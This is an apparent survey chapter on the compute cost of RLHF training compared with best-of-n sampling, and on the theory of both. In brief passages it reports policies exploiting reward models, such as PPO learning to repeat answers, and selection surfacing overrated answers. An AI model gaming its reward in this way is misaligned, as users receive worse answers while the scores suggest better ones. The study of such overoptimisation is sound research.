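Hydra-PPO uses about as much total memory as PPO with LoRA, but uses it for a batch of four instead of extra copies of the model. The time per sample drops from 18.75 seconds to 6.47 seconds. Almost all of the saving is in inference, and the update takes slightly longer.

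The joined version was even faster, but its answers were worse. With GPT-4 as judge, its win rate against the other methods averaged 46.5% over four datasets, compared with 55.5% for Hydra-PPO and 48.6% for ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

### The time taken by scoring

A reward model that outputs one number adds little time to a PPO step. In OpenRLHF's 7B run, scoring the answers and computing their token probabilities together took 33 of 471 seconds. Graders that write out a judgement are much slower.

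Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. Their grader, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, judges each answer against several written criteria and gives it an overall score. They trained with GSPO, a relative of GRPO, using 512 rollouts per step. Training ran on 16 H800 GPUs and the grader on another 16.

| Source of the reward | Seconds per step | Added time |
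|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 313 | – |
| Grader, after generation has finished | 563 | 79.9% |
| Grader, while generation continues | 449 | 43.5% |
| Faster grader, while generation continues | 337 | 7.7% |

The third and fourth rows use asynchronous scoring, in which the grader scores finished answers while the policy is still generating others. The fourth also uses an older model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, as the grader, which is faster but ranked answers less accurately in offline tests.

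These percentages measure waiting time and leave out the grader's own 16 GPUs. If we count all 16, a step takes 5.0 GPU-hours when the grader runs after generation and 3.0 in the fastest grader setting, compared with 1.4 with simple rules. The two grader figures are somewhat too high, because several runs shared the grading service.

For best-of-n, the more important number is the ratio of grading time to generation time. In the second row, generation took 156 seconds and grading took 247 on the same number of GPUs, so best-of-n with this grader would use more GPU time grading each candidate than generating it.

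### Making steps faster

A dedicated inference engine brings the largest measured gain. This is software built for generation, with a KV cache and with many small operations merged into fewer large ones. Shen and colleagues removed one feature at a time from their 70B system, whose step normally took 53.7 seconds:

- Without the engine, the step took 372.2 seconds, nearly seven times as long.
- With the engine but with the model still split as it is for training, it took 207.6 seconds.
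- When the system rebuilt the engine after each update, instead of loading new weights into the existing one, it took 169.0 seconds.
- When the policy had to wait for each reply from the critic, it took 82.8 seconds.

Sheng and colleagues report that HybridFlow, whose code developers know as verl, was on average 3.7 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat, 3.3 times as fast as OpenRLHF and 12.5 times as fast as NeMo-Aligner. They tested an early version of NeMo-Aligner that had no KV cache, which probably explains much of that gap. They also made every answer exactly 1,024 tokens long to keep the comparison fair, which removed the delays that long answers cause.

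OPPO recovers some of the remaining idle time by overlapping the stages. It sends each answer to the reward model in pieces, so the reward model can process the beginning while the policy is still generating the end. It also starts a few more prompts than the update needs, updates as soon as enough answers have finished, and carries the unfinished ones into the next step.

Yan and colleagues tested both techniques on Qwen2.5-7B with eight H200s. The standard TRL library took about 4,200 minutes to reach a given reward. Scoring early cut this to 3,500 minutes, carrying answers over cut it to 2,700, and doing both cut it to 2,300. Across all their tasks, OPPO was 1.8 to 2.8 times as fast as TRL. Its steps were only 1.26 times as fast as those of verl, a stronger baseline.

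*RPEG* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes software that searches for a good arrangement of models, GPUs and stages before training starts. On up to 256 NVIDIA GH200 chips, the software's PPO steps were a median of 1.49 times as fast as verl's, and at most 2.48 times as fast.

Speculative decoding speeds up generation. A small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the policy checks them all in one pass and keeps those that meet an acceptance rule. With the right rule, the answers have the same distribution as before, so training does not change. The method works best at the end of a step, when few answers remain and the GPU has spare capacity. Early in the step, checking many wrong predictions can take more time than the method saves.

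RLHFSpec therefore adjusts the number of guesses to the workload and moves answers between copies of the policy. It made generation about 2.1 times as fast as in verl, but the whole step only 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. The rest of the step limits how much any improvement in generation can help. If generation takes 68% of the step, even instant generation would make the step only about three times as fast.

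Serverless allocation reduces spending on idle GPUs by renting them only while they have work. *RLHFless* (Wei, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) predicts the length of each answer from the lengths of previous answers to the same prompt. This works fairly well because training returns to the same prompts, and about 70% of answer lengths changed by no more than 50 tokens from one pass over the data to the next. The system groups prompts with similar predicted lengths, so that some GPUs finish early and can be released.

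On 16 L40S GPUs with models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, RLHFless was up to 1.35 times as fast as a version built on verl without these features, and used up to 44.8% fewer GPU-seconds. Wei and colleagues tested larger models only in simulation. Using fewer GPU-seconds saves money only if the provider bills by the second, and a developer who owns the GPUs benefits only if other work can use them.

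### Training on stale rollouts

Asynchronous training removes the wait between steps by having some GPUs generate continuously while others update the policy. The rollouts in an update may therefore come from an older version of the weights, and their staleness is the number of updates since that version. Besta and colleagues use the term "bounded asynchrony" for systems that set a maximum staleness.

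PPO can learn from somewhat stale rollouts because it uses the ratio between each token's current probability and its probability when the policy generated it. But the clipping that keeps updates small discards information from old rollouts, because more of their tokens have ratios already past the limit. The policy may also have stopped making the mistakes that training on an old rollout would correct.

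Yan and colleagues found that at a staleness of five steps, the reward rose more slowly per step and the final model was worse. They measured 109.9 seconds per step for AReaL, an asynchronous system, and 125.4 for verl in its basic configuration. AReaL would lose that advantage if stale rollouts made it need 14% more steps.

Mild staleness seems to do little harm. OPPO finished 78% of answers in the step that started them and delayed another 20% by one step. The 7B model trained with OPPO had an average accuracy on five benchmarks within 0.02 percentage points of the 7B model trained with TRL, and the 3B model scored 0.48 points higher than its TRL counterpart.

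### The number of steps

A profile measures the time one step takes, but the GPU time for a whole run also depends on how many steps the policy needs. That number varies far more than step time does between good systems. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, the reward levelled off after about 80 steps for a 3B model learning to write code. A 7B model answering questions from Stack Exchange, a network of Q&A sites, needed about 600 steps, and a 3B model on the same questions needed about 1,000. At their usual batch size of 112, that is about 9,000 to 112,000 rollouts. At the 405B system's 46 GPU-hours per step, 80 steps would take about 3,700 GPU-hours and 1,000 steps about 46,000.

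Even when the reward has levelled off, the GPU time spent on training may not have improved the model, because the reward is only a proxy for quality. Santacroce and colleagues also trained on Stack Exchange questions, and there PPO with LoRA lowered the model's win rate from 51.7% to 49.4%, because the policy had often learned to repeat its answers.

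## What developers have disclosed about cost and use

In 2022, OpenAI published one of the few complete accounts of the compute used for RLHF, covering InstructGPT. Training the 175-billion-parameter policy with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days. Supervised fine-tuning of a model that size took 4.9, and pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640. A petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second sustained for a day, so the PPO run used about $5.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. This was 12 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning used, but only 1.6% as much as pretraining. OpenAI considered the expense worthwhile because RLHF had made the models more helpful to customers than increasing their size a hundredfold had.

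The figure of 60 petaflop/s-days covers one training run with the final method, including extra training on ordinary text that PPO doesn't require. It excludes experimental runs and the collection of human judgements. OpenAI said only that the total cost, including these, was a fraction of GPT-3's.

If prompts and answers are 500 tokens each, as in the worked example, best-of-16 with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model would add $2.8 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per query. At that rate, the real PPO run would break even after about 1.8 million queries. The earlier estimate for models in these proportions was 64,000 queries, but it assumed only 100,000 rollouts and no training on ordinary text.

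### A PPO run for 32 GPU-hours

Academic runs can be far smaller. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 7B with PPO on two workstation-class GPUs. Each policy took about 16 hours, or 32 GPU-hours, for 200 steps of 64 rollouts each. They kept the runs small by training only LoRA weights, storing the models at 8 bits per parameter and capping answers at 156 tokens on two of their three datasets. The reward models took another 2 to 12 GPU-hours each, and best-of-n would have needed them too.

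Such a run produces 12,800 rollouts. At the worked example's rate of 0.43 queries per rollout, it would break even with best-of-16 after about 5,500 queries. The 32 GPU-hours do not include the search for good settings, although Singhal and colleagues generally saw no improvement from longer runs of up to 400 steps.

The benefit of those GPU-hours is less clear. The table gives win rates against the supervised model, as judged by language models. In the "length reward" column, PPO used no reward model and rewarded answers only for being close to a target length, which was longer than the supervised model's average. In the last column, the supervised model wrote eight answers and the longest was the output.

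| Dataset | Tokens per answer before PPO | Tokens after PPO | Win rate, PPO | Win rate, PPO with length reward | Win rate, longest of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 100 | 230 | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack Exchange (technical questions) | 203 | 257 | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD (conversations) | 59 | 94 | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The learned reward model did hardly better than a rule about length. Training on length did beat picking the longest answer on all three datasets, though only narrowly on Stack Exchange, so PPO changed something other than length as well. (This doesn't tell us how best-of-8 with the learned reward model would have done.)

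The break-even calculations so far assumed that a trained policy's answers are as long as the untrained model's. But on the WebGPT questions, one answer from the PPO policy used as many tokens as 2.3 answers from the supervised model. Best-of-2 would therefore have generated fewer tokens per query than the trained policy, and if we ignore scoring, the training run would never have broken even against it. The difference in length hardly affects the comparison with best-of-16.

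### Reinforcement learning's share of the compute

InstructGPT's proportions no longer hold at the largest developers. In a November talk at Cornell University, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) showed a chart of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their compute, as estimated by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, pretraining falls from 67% to 7%, while post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, rises from 5% to 55%. Lambert took the chart from the news site OfficeChai. The figures for the later quarters are estimates, and neither company has confirmed them.

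Post-training thus goes from about a thirteenth of pretraining to about eight times as much. We can't compare these ratios directly with InstructGPT's 1.6%, which is the ratio of one final run to another, because a company's total compute also includes experiments, failed runs and models it never releases.

SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* traces OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series to one pretrained model, GPT-4o, and attributes 18 months of progress to post-training alone. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, OpenAI focused on post-training because it gave better marginal returns, but could not yet scale it to the amount of compute used for GPT-4.5. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, relays a disclosure by Cursor, which makes a programming tool, that it used more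 compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model.

Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic later clarified that this includes reinforcement learning, according to a LessWrong post by backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A commenter replied that the largest models could have used more, since Anthropic said only "most". If reinforcement learning took a tenth of $10^{26}$ FLOP, it would have used as much compute as about 1,900 of InstructGPT's PPO runs.

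The same disclosure suggests why developers pay for reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but scored 130 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Radar Digital attributes such gains to reinforcement learning.

### Research against serving

Whether a company prefers to train or sample also depends on how much it already spends on answering queries. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies submit before selling shares to the public. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that, according to the filing, the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, most of it on research and development. The company estimated that less than a third went to serving customers.

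Suppose Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on serving over the six months. If that cost rose in proportion to the number of answers, using best-of-4 on every query would add $7.5 billion, before the cost of scoring the answers. This is nearly as much as Anthropic's whole compute bill for the period. The estimate is high, because the prompt could be processed once for all four answers, but it shows why a company of this size would hesitate to use best-of-n for all its traffic.

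Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending has since grown quickly, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI split its compute more evenly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute went to serving users in 2025, and a smaller share in 2024. Multiplying the cost of every answer would therefore have affected a larger part of OpenAI's budget.

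### What this reinforcement learning consists of

Most of the new spending goes to methods other than PPO against a model of human preferences. According to Lambert's talk, the standard recipe has changed since InstructGPT, which had a supervised stage, a reward model and PPO. By January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 had made large-scale reinforcement learning with GRPO the centre of the process, mostly to teach reasoning. In 2026, several developers train separate specialist models and then distil their skills into one model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says that reinforcement learning teaches Claude to solve science problems and write code, as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic has not published how much compute goes to each.

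The tasks have also become much longer. Microsoft AI published a chart, which Lambert reproduces, of a million rollouts from one day of a production training run:

| Type of task | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Questions about images | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
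| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

In each turn, the model writes something and gets a reply, for example from a program it has run. The durations therefore include time spent waiting for other software, so they don't convert directly into GPU-hours. Lambert thinks the longest rollouts probably contain millions of tokens each.

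Besides length, language-model graders add to the large amount of compute these runs use. OpenAI has said that monitoring its models' reasoning adds about 20% to the inference compute being monitored.

The same tradeoff between training and inference compute applies to the choice between PPO and best-of-n. The developer uses compute for generation and updates in advance, and the finished policy needs only one attempt per query. GRPO with a program as the checker and no KL penalty takes about 8N FLOP per token, with 2N for generation and 6N for the update. The 15 extra attempts in a best-of-16 query take 30N per token of one attempt. Each training rollout therefore adds about 0.27 queries to the break-even volume, if the rollouts are as long as the users' tasks and scoring takes little compute. This is not far from the 0.43 in the PPO example. By this count, the million rollouts that Microsoft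 AI generated in a day took as much compute as the extra attempts in about 270,000 best-of-16 queries.

Training for skills such as fixing bugs mostly does not need to be repeated for each preference profile, because users who want different tones or levels of caution all want the bug fixed. A frontier developer's total spending on reinforcement learning is therefore a poor guide to the cost of adding a profile. The 60 petaflop/s-days used for InstructGPT and the 32 GPU-hours used by Singhal and colleagues are better guides, because both runs trained a policy against a reward model built from preferences.

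### Best-of-n in model releases

The clearest disclosures of best-of-n with a learned scorer come from benchmark results in launch announcements. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, which introduced o1 in September 2024, reported results on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. o1 averaged 74% with one sample per problem, 83% with a majority vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples. The last two results differ in both the number of samples and the選 method used to select an answer, so the ten-point gain can't be attributed to the scorer alone.

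In February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 78.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using extended reasoning and a single sample. It scored 84.8% with the compute of 256 independent samples and a learned scoring model. Anthropic said in *Claude's extended thinking* that the second method was not available in the model it was releasing.

In May 2025, Anthropic used best-of-n sampling with its Claude 4 models on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. The system made several attempts at each bug, discarded those that broke the project's existing tests, and used an internal scoring model to pick from the rest. This raised Claude Opus 4's score from 72.5% to 79.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%. Anthropic did not say how many attempts the system made. Some of the gain must have come from the tests,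 which a user asking for advice or an essay couldn't supply.

These results show that laboratories have trained scorers good enough to raise the accuracy of strong models by several points. They are weak evidence about how everyday products work. The "Pro" tiers of chat services may use their extra computation for voting, longer reasoning or combining several drafts, none of which is best-of-n with a reward model.

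### The price of many long attempts

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet's GPQA result, each sample could use 64,000 tokens of reasoning, so 256 samples could use 16.4 million tokens on a single question. At Anthropic's list price at the time, $15 per million output tokens, that would cost up to $246, compared with at most about $1 for one sample. The extra samples raised the score by 6.6 percentage points. The added cost may be reasonable for a question that would otherwise take a laboratory's expert a day, but not for ordinary chat.

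Long answers also take more computation per token. In the 7-billion-parameter model of the worked example, attention adds less than 2% to the computation at a context of 1,000 tokens, but at about 53,000 tokens it takes as much computation as the rest of the forward pass. Generating 100,000 tokens instead of 500 therefore takes about 380 times as many FLOP, although the answer is only 200 times as long. Many newer models reduce this extra computation by using more efficient forms of attention.

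Memory becomes a problem even sooner. A 100,000-token answer from Mistral-7B needs 13 GB of cache, and sixteen need 210 GB, compared with 1.1 GB for the sixteen short answers in the worked example. An 80 GB GPU can hold the policy and at most five of the long answers. The developer has to use more GPUs or generate the answers in several rounds, and loses most of the benefit of large batches.

Tasks that involve other software also use resources besides the GPU. Sixteen attempts at a software-engineering task of Microsoft AI's median length would take almost 25 hours of running time in total. If they ran in parallel, each would need its own copy of the code and of the programs that the model uses, and the user would have to wait for the slowest. Some actions, such as sending an email or placing an order, can't be tried sixteen times unless the system simulates them.

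The compute needed for scoring depends on how much the reward model reads. Reading a whole rollout of a million tokens takes about as much arithmetic as a policy of the same size used to generate it. If the reward model reads only the finished result, such as the changed lines of code, scoring takes almost no compute, but the reward model can't detect whether the policy used a bad method to reach that result.

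A developer with compute for sixteen attempts could instead let the model work sixteen times as long on one. Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) distinguishes methods that a model learns in training, such as longer reasoning or coordinating several agents, from those that a developer applies from outside, such as voting. Tillman thinks many of the most effective methods are learned. Early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 seem to have gained little from reasoning beyond the lengths they had seen in training, so parallel sampling was a natural way to use more compute. Tillman believes that laboratories have begun to overcome this limit in the past year, perhaps only in some domains. Where they have, best-of-n competes with a single longer attempt as well as with a trained policy.

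## What theory says about best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling changes the distribution of answers users receive without changing the model's weights. The procedure is simple enough that we can work out this distribution exactly and compare it with the one reinforcement learning aims for. For simplicity, we first treat the proxy reward as the only measure of quality, then account for the reward model's mistakes.

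### The distribution of the selected answer

Take a single prompt, and suppose that no two answers get the same score. Let F(y) be the percentile of answer y, meaning the probability that a fresh sample from the reference model scores no higher than y. Best-of-n returns y if one of the n draws is y and the other n − 1 all score lower. Any of the n draws could be the one that produces y, and each of the others scores lower with probability F(y), so

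$$\pi_n(y \mid x) = n\,F(y)^{\,n-1}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

With n = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes 13.8 times as likely as before, and a median answer becomes 1/2,048 as likely. The best possible answer, with F = 1, becomes 16 times as likely, and in general best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely.

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_n/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the selected answers, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log F. The percentiles of fresh samples follow a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so the highest of n percentiles has density $n u^{n-1}$, and the average of its logarithm is −1/n. Therefore

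$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The same density gives the proxy win rate, which is how often the reward model prefers the selected answer to one fresh sample. An answer at percentile u wins with probability u, and the average of u under that density is n/(n + 1). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a shorter argument. If we draw n + 1 samples and best-of-n selects from n of them, the remaining sample scores highest with probability 1/(n + 1), so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1).

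| n | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy win rate | Average gain in score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 2.34 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.9% | 3.25 |

The last column assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution. In that case, the average gain can't exceed $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations, a classical bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses in its analysis of best-of-n. Going from 16 samples to 1,024 takes 64 times as much computation but less than doubles the gain.

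Other methods face a similar limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that if very high scores are about as rare as in a normal distribution, or rarer, the average gain of any method grows at most in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

### When the KL formula is too high

Many papers have used log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, because a real model can generate the same answer twice. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the good one with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$, which is less than double the original 1/2, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing with n. The win rate is also below n/(n + 1) for n > 1, and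 it approaches only 75% because half of the comparisons end in a tie.

The error depends on how likely repeats are. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. For n = 16 and δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. Any particular essay or long explanation should easily stay below that probability, but a short factual answer may not. When Beirami and colleagues asked Gemma 9B, a Google model, for the capital of France, the formula was clearly too high once n reached about 20.

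The formula never underestimates the KL divergence, so any error it introduced into published comparisons would have understated how much best-of-n gains for a given divergence.

### What reinforcement learning aims for instead

The best policy for the KL-penalised objective reweights the reference model's answers by $e^{r/\beta}$, which is called exponential tilting. Best-of-n reweights them by $nF^{n-1}$ instead. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) point out in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that both belong to a family of policies that reweight these answers by a non-decreasing function of the reward.

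Tilting is very sensitive to the size of the scores, which best-of-n ignores. At β = 0.1, if one answer scores one point higher than another, tilting multiplies its probability relative to the other's by about 22,000.

We can also write best-of-n as a tilting, because $F^{n-1}$ equals $e^{(n-1)\log F}$. It is therefore the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective when the reward is log F and β is 1/(n − 1), or 0.067 for n = 16. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove that, for single-step answers with no ties, the two methods give identical distributions only if there is a highest possible score and the share of answers scoring below any given level shrinks exponentially as that level drops.

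A real reward model's scores need not have that shape. If they follow a normal distribution, tilting shifts the whole distribution upwards without changing its spread. Tilting's objective contains the average score, and at the same KL divergence as best-of-16, tilting raises that average by 1.92 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for best-of-16. But the tilted policy beats a fresh sample only 91.2% of the time, compared with 94.1% for best-of-16.

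The two distributions also become more similar as answers get longer, at least in simplified models of language. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows this when tokens are independent and the reward is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones.

These results explain why the two methods can behave similarly, but they don't help in choosing n. In them, n grows as $e^{m\delta}$, where m is the number of tokens and δ is the allowed KL divergence per token. With 500 tokens and 0.1 nats per token, n would be about $5 \times 10^{21}$. Also, only the per-token divergence between the two distributions shrinks to zero, so they could still differ considerably over a long answer.

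### Best-of-n is nearly optimal for its KL divergence

Gui and colleagues asked which policy has the highest proxy win rate against the reference model at a given KL divergence. A policy's win rate is the average of F over its answers, so this is the usual KL-penalised problem with F in place of the score. The solution is a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{cF}$, where a larger c allows more divergence. Its win rate W and KL divergence D are

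$$W = \frac{e^c}{e^c - 1} - \frac{1}{c}, \qquad D = cW - \log\frac{e^c - 1}{c}$$

At the KL divergence of best-of-2, this policy wins 67.6% of comparisons and best-of-2 wins 66.7%, which is the largest gap at any n. The figures are 80.4% and 80.0% for best-of-4, and 94.13% and 94.12% for best-of-16. So if answers never repeat, no reinforcement learning run can beat best-of-16's proxy win rate by more than about 0.01 percentage points without moving further from the reference model.

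Developers care about the KL divergence because a policy that stays close to the reference model should keep its other abilities. It is an imperfect measure of that, though. Gui and colleagues found that models with similar estimated KL divergence could write answers of very different lengths. They also argue that best-of-n has an advantage here, because a training run has to estimate its KL divergence from a limited number of samples and can exploit errors in the estimate. Best-of-n never needs the estimate. (They went on to design BoNBoN, a method for training a model to imitate best-of-n.)

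### The price of moving further

The theorem compares policies at equal KL divergence but doesn't account for the compute needed to reach it. For large n, best-of-n's KL divergence is about log n − 1, so reaching a given KL divergence takes roughly $e^{\mathrm{KL}+1}$ samples per query. That is about 400 samples for 5 nats, 60,000 for 10 nats, and 1.3 billion for 20 nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) report in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that KL divergence rises steadily during reinforcement learning. The trained policy needs only one sample per query, regardless of when training stopped.

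Suppose only one in 1,000 of the reference model's answers to some prompt is really good. The probability that n draws contain at least one such answer is $1 - 0.999^n$. This is 1.6% for 16 draws, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 draws. In the worked example with 7-billion-parameter models, generating and scoring 3,000 answers takes about $6.3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP, so a PPO run that made such answers routine would break even after about 220 queries.

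Beirami and colleagues analyse a procedure that keeps sampling until an answer's score passes a threshold. If one answer in 16 passes, the procedure takes 16 draws on average, like best-of-16, and has a slightly higher proxy win rate, 96.9% instead of 94.1%. But it also moves further from the reference model. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives its KL divergence as minus the logarithm of the probability of passing, which is 2.77 nats here, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16. The expected number of draws is still inversely proportional to the probability of passing.

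Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that matching a policy that makes good answers M times as likely as the reference model does can take about M samples, even with a perfect reward model. This holds for every method that can only sample from the reference model and score the samples, however it chooses among them.

Training can avoid needing so many samples because it changes an answer one choice at a time. Suppose a good answer requires ten separate choices, and the reference model gets each right half the time. All ten are right in one answer out of 1,024, so best-of-n again needs about 3,000 samples. If training raises the chance of getting each choice right to 95%, 60% of answers get all ten right, at a KL divergence of 4.9 nats from the reference model.

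With twenty choices, the KL divergence only doubles, to 9.9 nats, and the trained policy still succeeds in 36% of its answers, but best-of-n would need about three million samples. The number of samples grows faster than the KL divergence because the divergences of separate choices add, while the probabilities of getting each one right by luck multiply.

Training can also make a rare kind of good answer more common as it proceeds. If such an answer appears once in 1,000 samples, 100,000 rollouts will contain about 100 examples even if the policy never improves. Each update that makes it more likely produces more examples for the next update, and nine doublings raise its frequency from 0.1% to about 51%. Best-of-n doesn't update the policy, so the frequency stays at 0.1% for every query.

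This works only if good answers share something across prompts, such as a habit of checking a calculation. If each prompt has a rare solution unrelated to the others, training on one prompt teaches the policy little about the next. The policy also has to produce some good or partly good answers by chance at the start, because otherwise no score will move it toward better ones.

### When the reward model makes mistakes

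Drawing more samples helps find the reward model's mistakes just as much as it helps find rare good answers. If one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the top score, a user who receives a single sample sees it 0.1% of the time. With best-of-16, the user sees it 1.6% of the time, and with best-of-1,000, 63% of the time. True reward can therefore rise at first and then fall as n grows. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to this pattern.

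Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, so an error that is rare among ordinary answers becomes at most n times as common among selected ones. Two theoretical papers that share an author, Adam Block, build on this fact but reach conclusions that seem to conflict.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure success by expected true reward. They compare an algorithm with some better policy π* and call the difference in expected true reward the regret. They assume that the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's answers is ε². How well any algorithm can do also depends on coverage, which describes how far the reference model already produces the answers that π* favours:

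$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

If π* always picks at random from the best 1% of the reference model's answers, it makes each of them 100 times as likely, so C = 100. A smaller C means better coverage.

Huang and colleagues first prove that no algorithm can guarantee a regret much below $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. For best-of-n, with rewards between 0 and 1 and leaving out constants and logarithms, their guarantee is

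$$\text{regret} \lesssim \frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

As n grows, the first term shrinks because the draws are more likely to include an answer as good as those of π*, and the second grows because they are also more likely to include an answer that the reward model overrates. If C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are equal at n = 100, where each is 0.1, while the lower limit for any algorithm is about 0.03.

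They also prove that a tighter calculation couldn't remove this gap in the worst case. Making ε 1,000 times smaller can reduce the lower limit 1,000-fold but best-of-n's worst-case regret only about 100-fold, even if the developer picks the ideal n each time.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, trusts high scores less. It gives each answer the weight

$$w(y) = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

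and sets λ so that the average weight is 1. With four answers that score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and β = 0.1, λ is 0.4 and the weights are 3, 0, 1 and 0. The algorithm then goes through the samples and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, so it favours the 0.7 answer over the 0.5 answer by three to one. Best-of-4 would always return the 0.7 answer.

The weights depend on β and hardly at all on n, so drawing more samples doesn't make the algorithm exploit the reward model's errors more. With a well-chosen β, the algorithm's regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. In the example with C = 10, achieving this takes roughly 300 samples instead of 100.

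Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic method with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on three sets of questions with four reward models and up to 8,192 samples per question. The method had a higher average accuracy than best-of-n in 8 of the 12 combinations, although many of the differences were within the margin of error. With the smallest reward model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-8,192 was 5.6% less accurate than a single sample, while the pessimistic method was 0.9% more accurate than a single sample.

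That comparison favours the pessimistic method, because they tuned its β but left n at 8,192. Sriraman and Block note that in these experiments best-of-n with a tuned n was mostly either more accurate than the pessimistic method or needed fewer samples.

### Why best-of-n can be both suboptimal and optimal

Sriraman and Block instead measure success by the win rate against the reference model. They measure the reward model's error by the pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$, which is how often the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two random answers is better (a tie in only one of them counts as half a disagreement). They argue that this is closer to practice, because developers train reward models on comparisons and never observe a true numerical reward, and they question whether such a number exists.

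Under these assumptions, and again without logarithms, the regret of best-of-n is at most about

$$n\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_n(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term is the part of π*'s probability that exceeds n times the reference model's, which n samples can't reproduce. If π* picks from the best 1% of answers, this term is 0.84 at n = 16 and zero once n reaches 100. Sriraman and Block prove that no method of selecting among samples can improve on the best value of this sum by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case, so best-of-n with a well-tuned n is essentially optimal in that sense.

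Both results hold because a win rate ignores how much better or worse an answer is. A system whose answers are one point better than the alternative's 98% of the time and 100 points worse the other 2% has a win rate of 98%, but its expected reward is about one point lower. In the cases Huang and colleagues use to show that best-of-n is suboptimal, a great deal of reward likewise depends on a small set of unlikely answers, and mistakes about so few answers hardly affect the win rate.

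Either measure of error can also be large while the other is small. A reward model that doubles every true score has no pairwise error but may have a large squared error. If most answers are almost equally good, tiny errors in the scores can put nearly a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order while the squared error stays close to zero.

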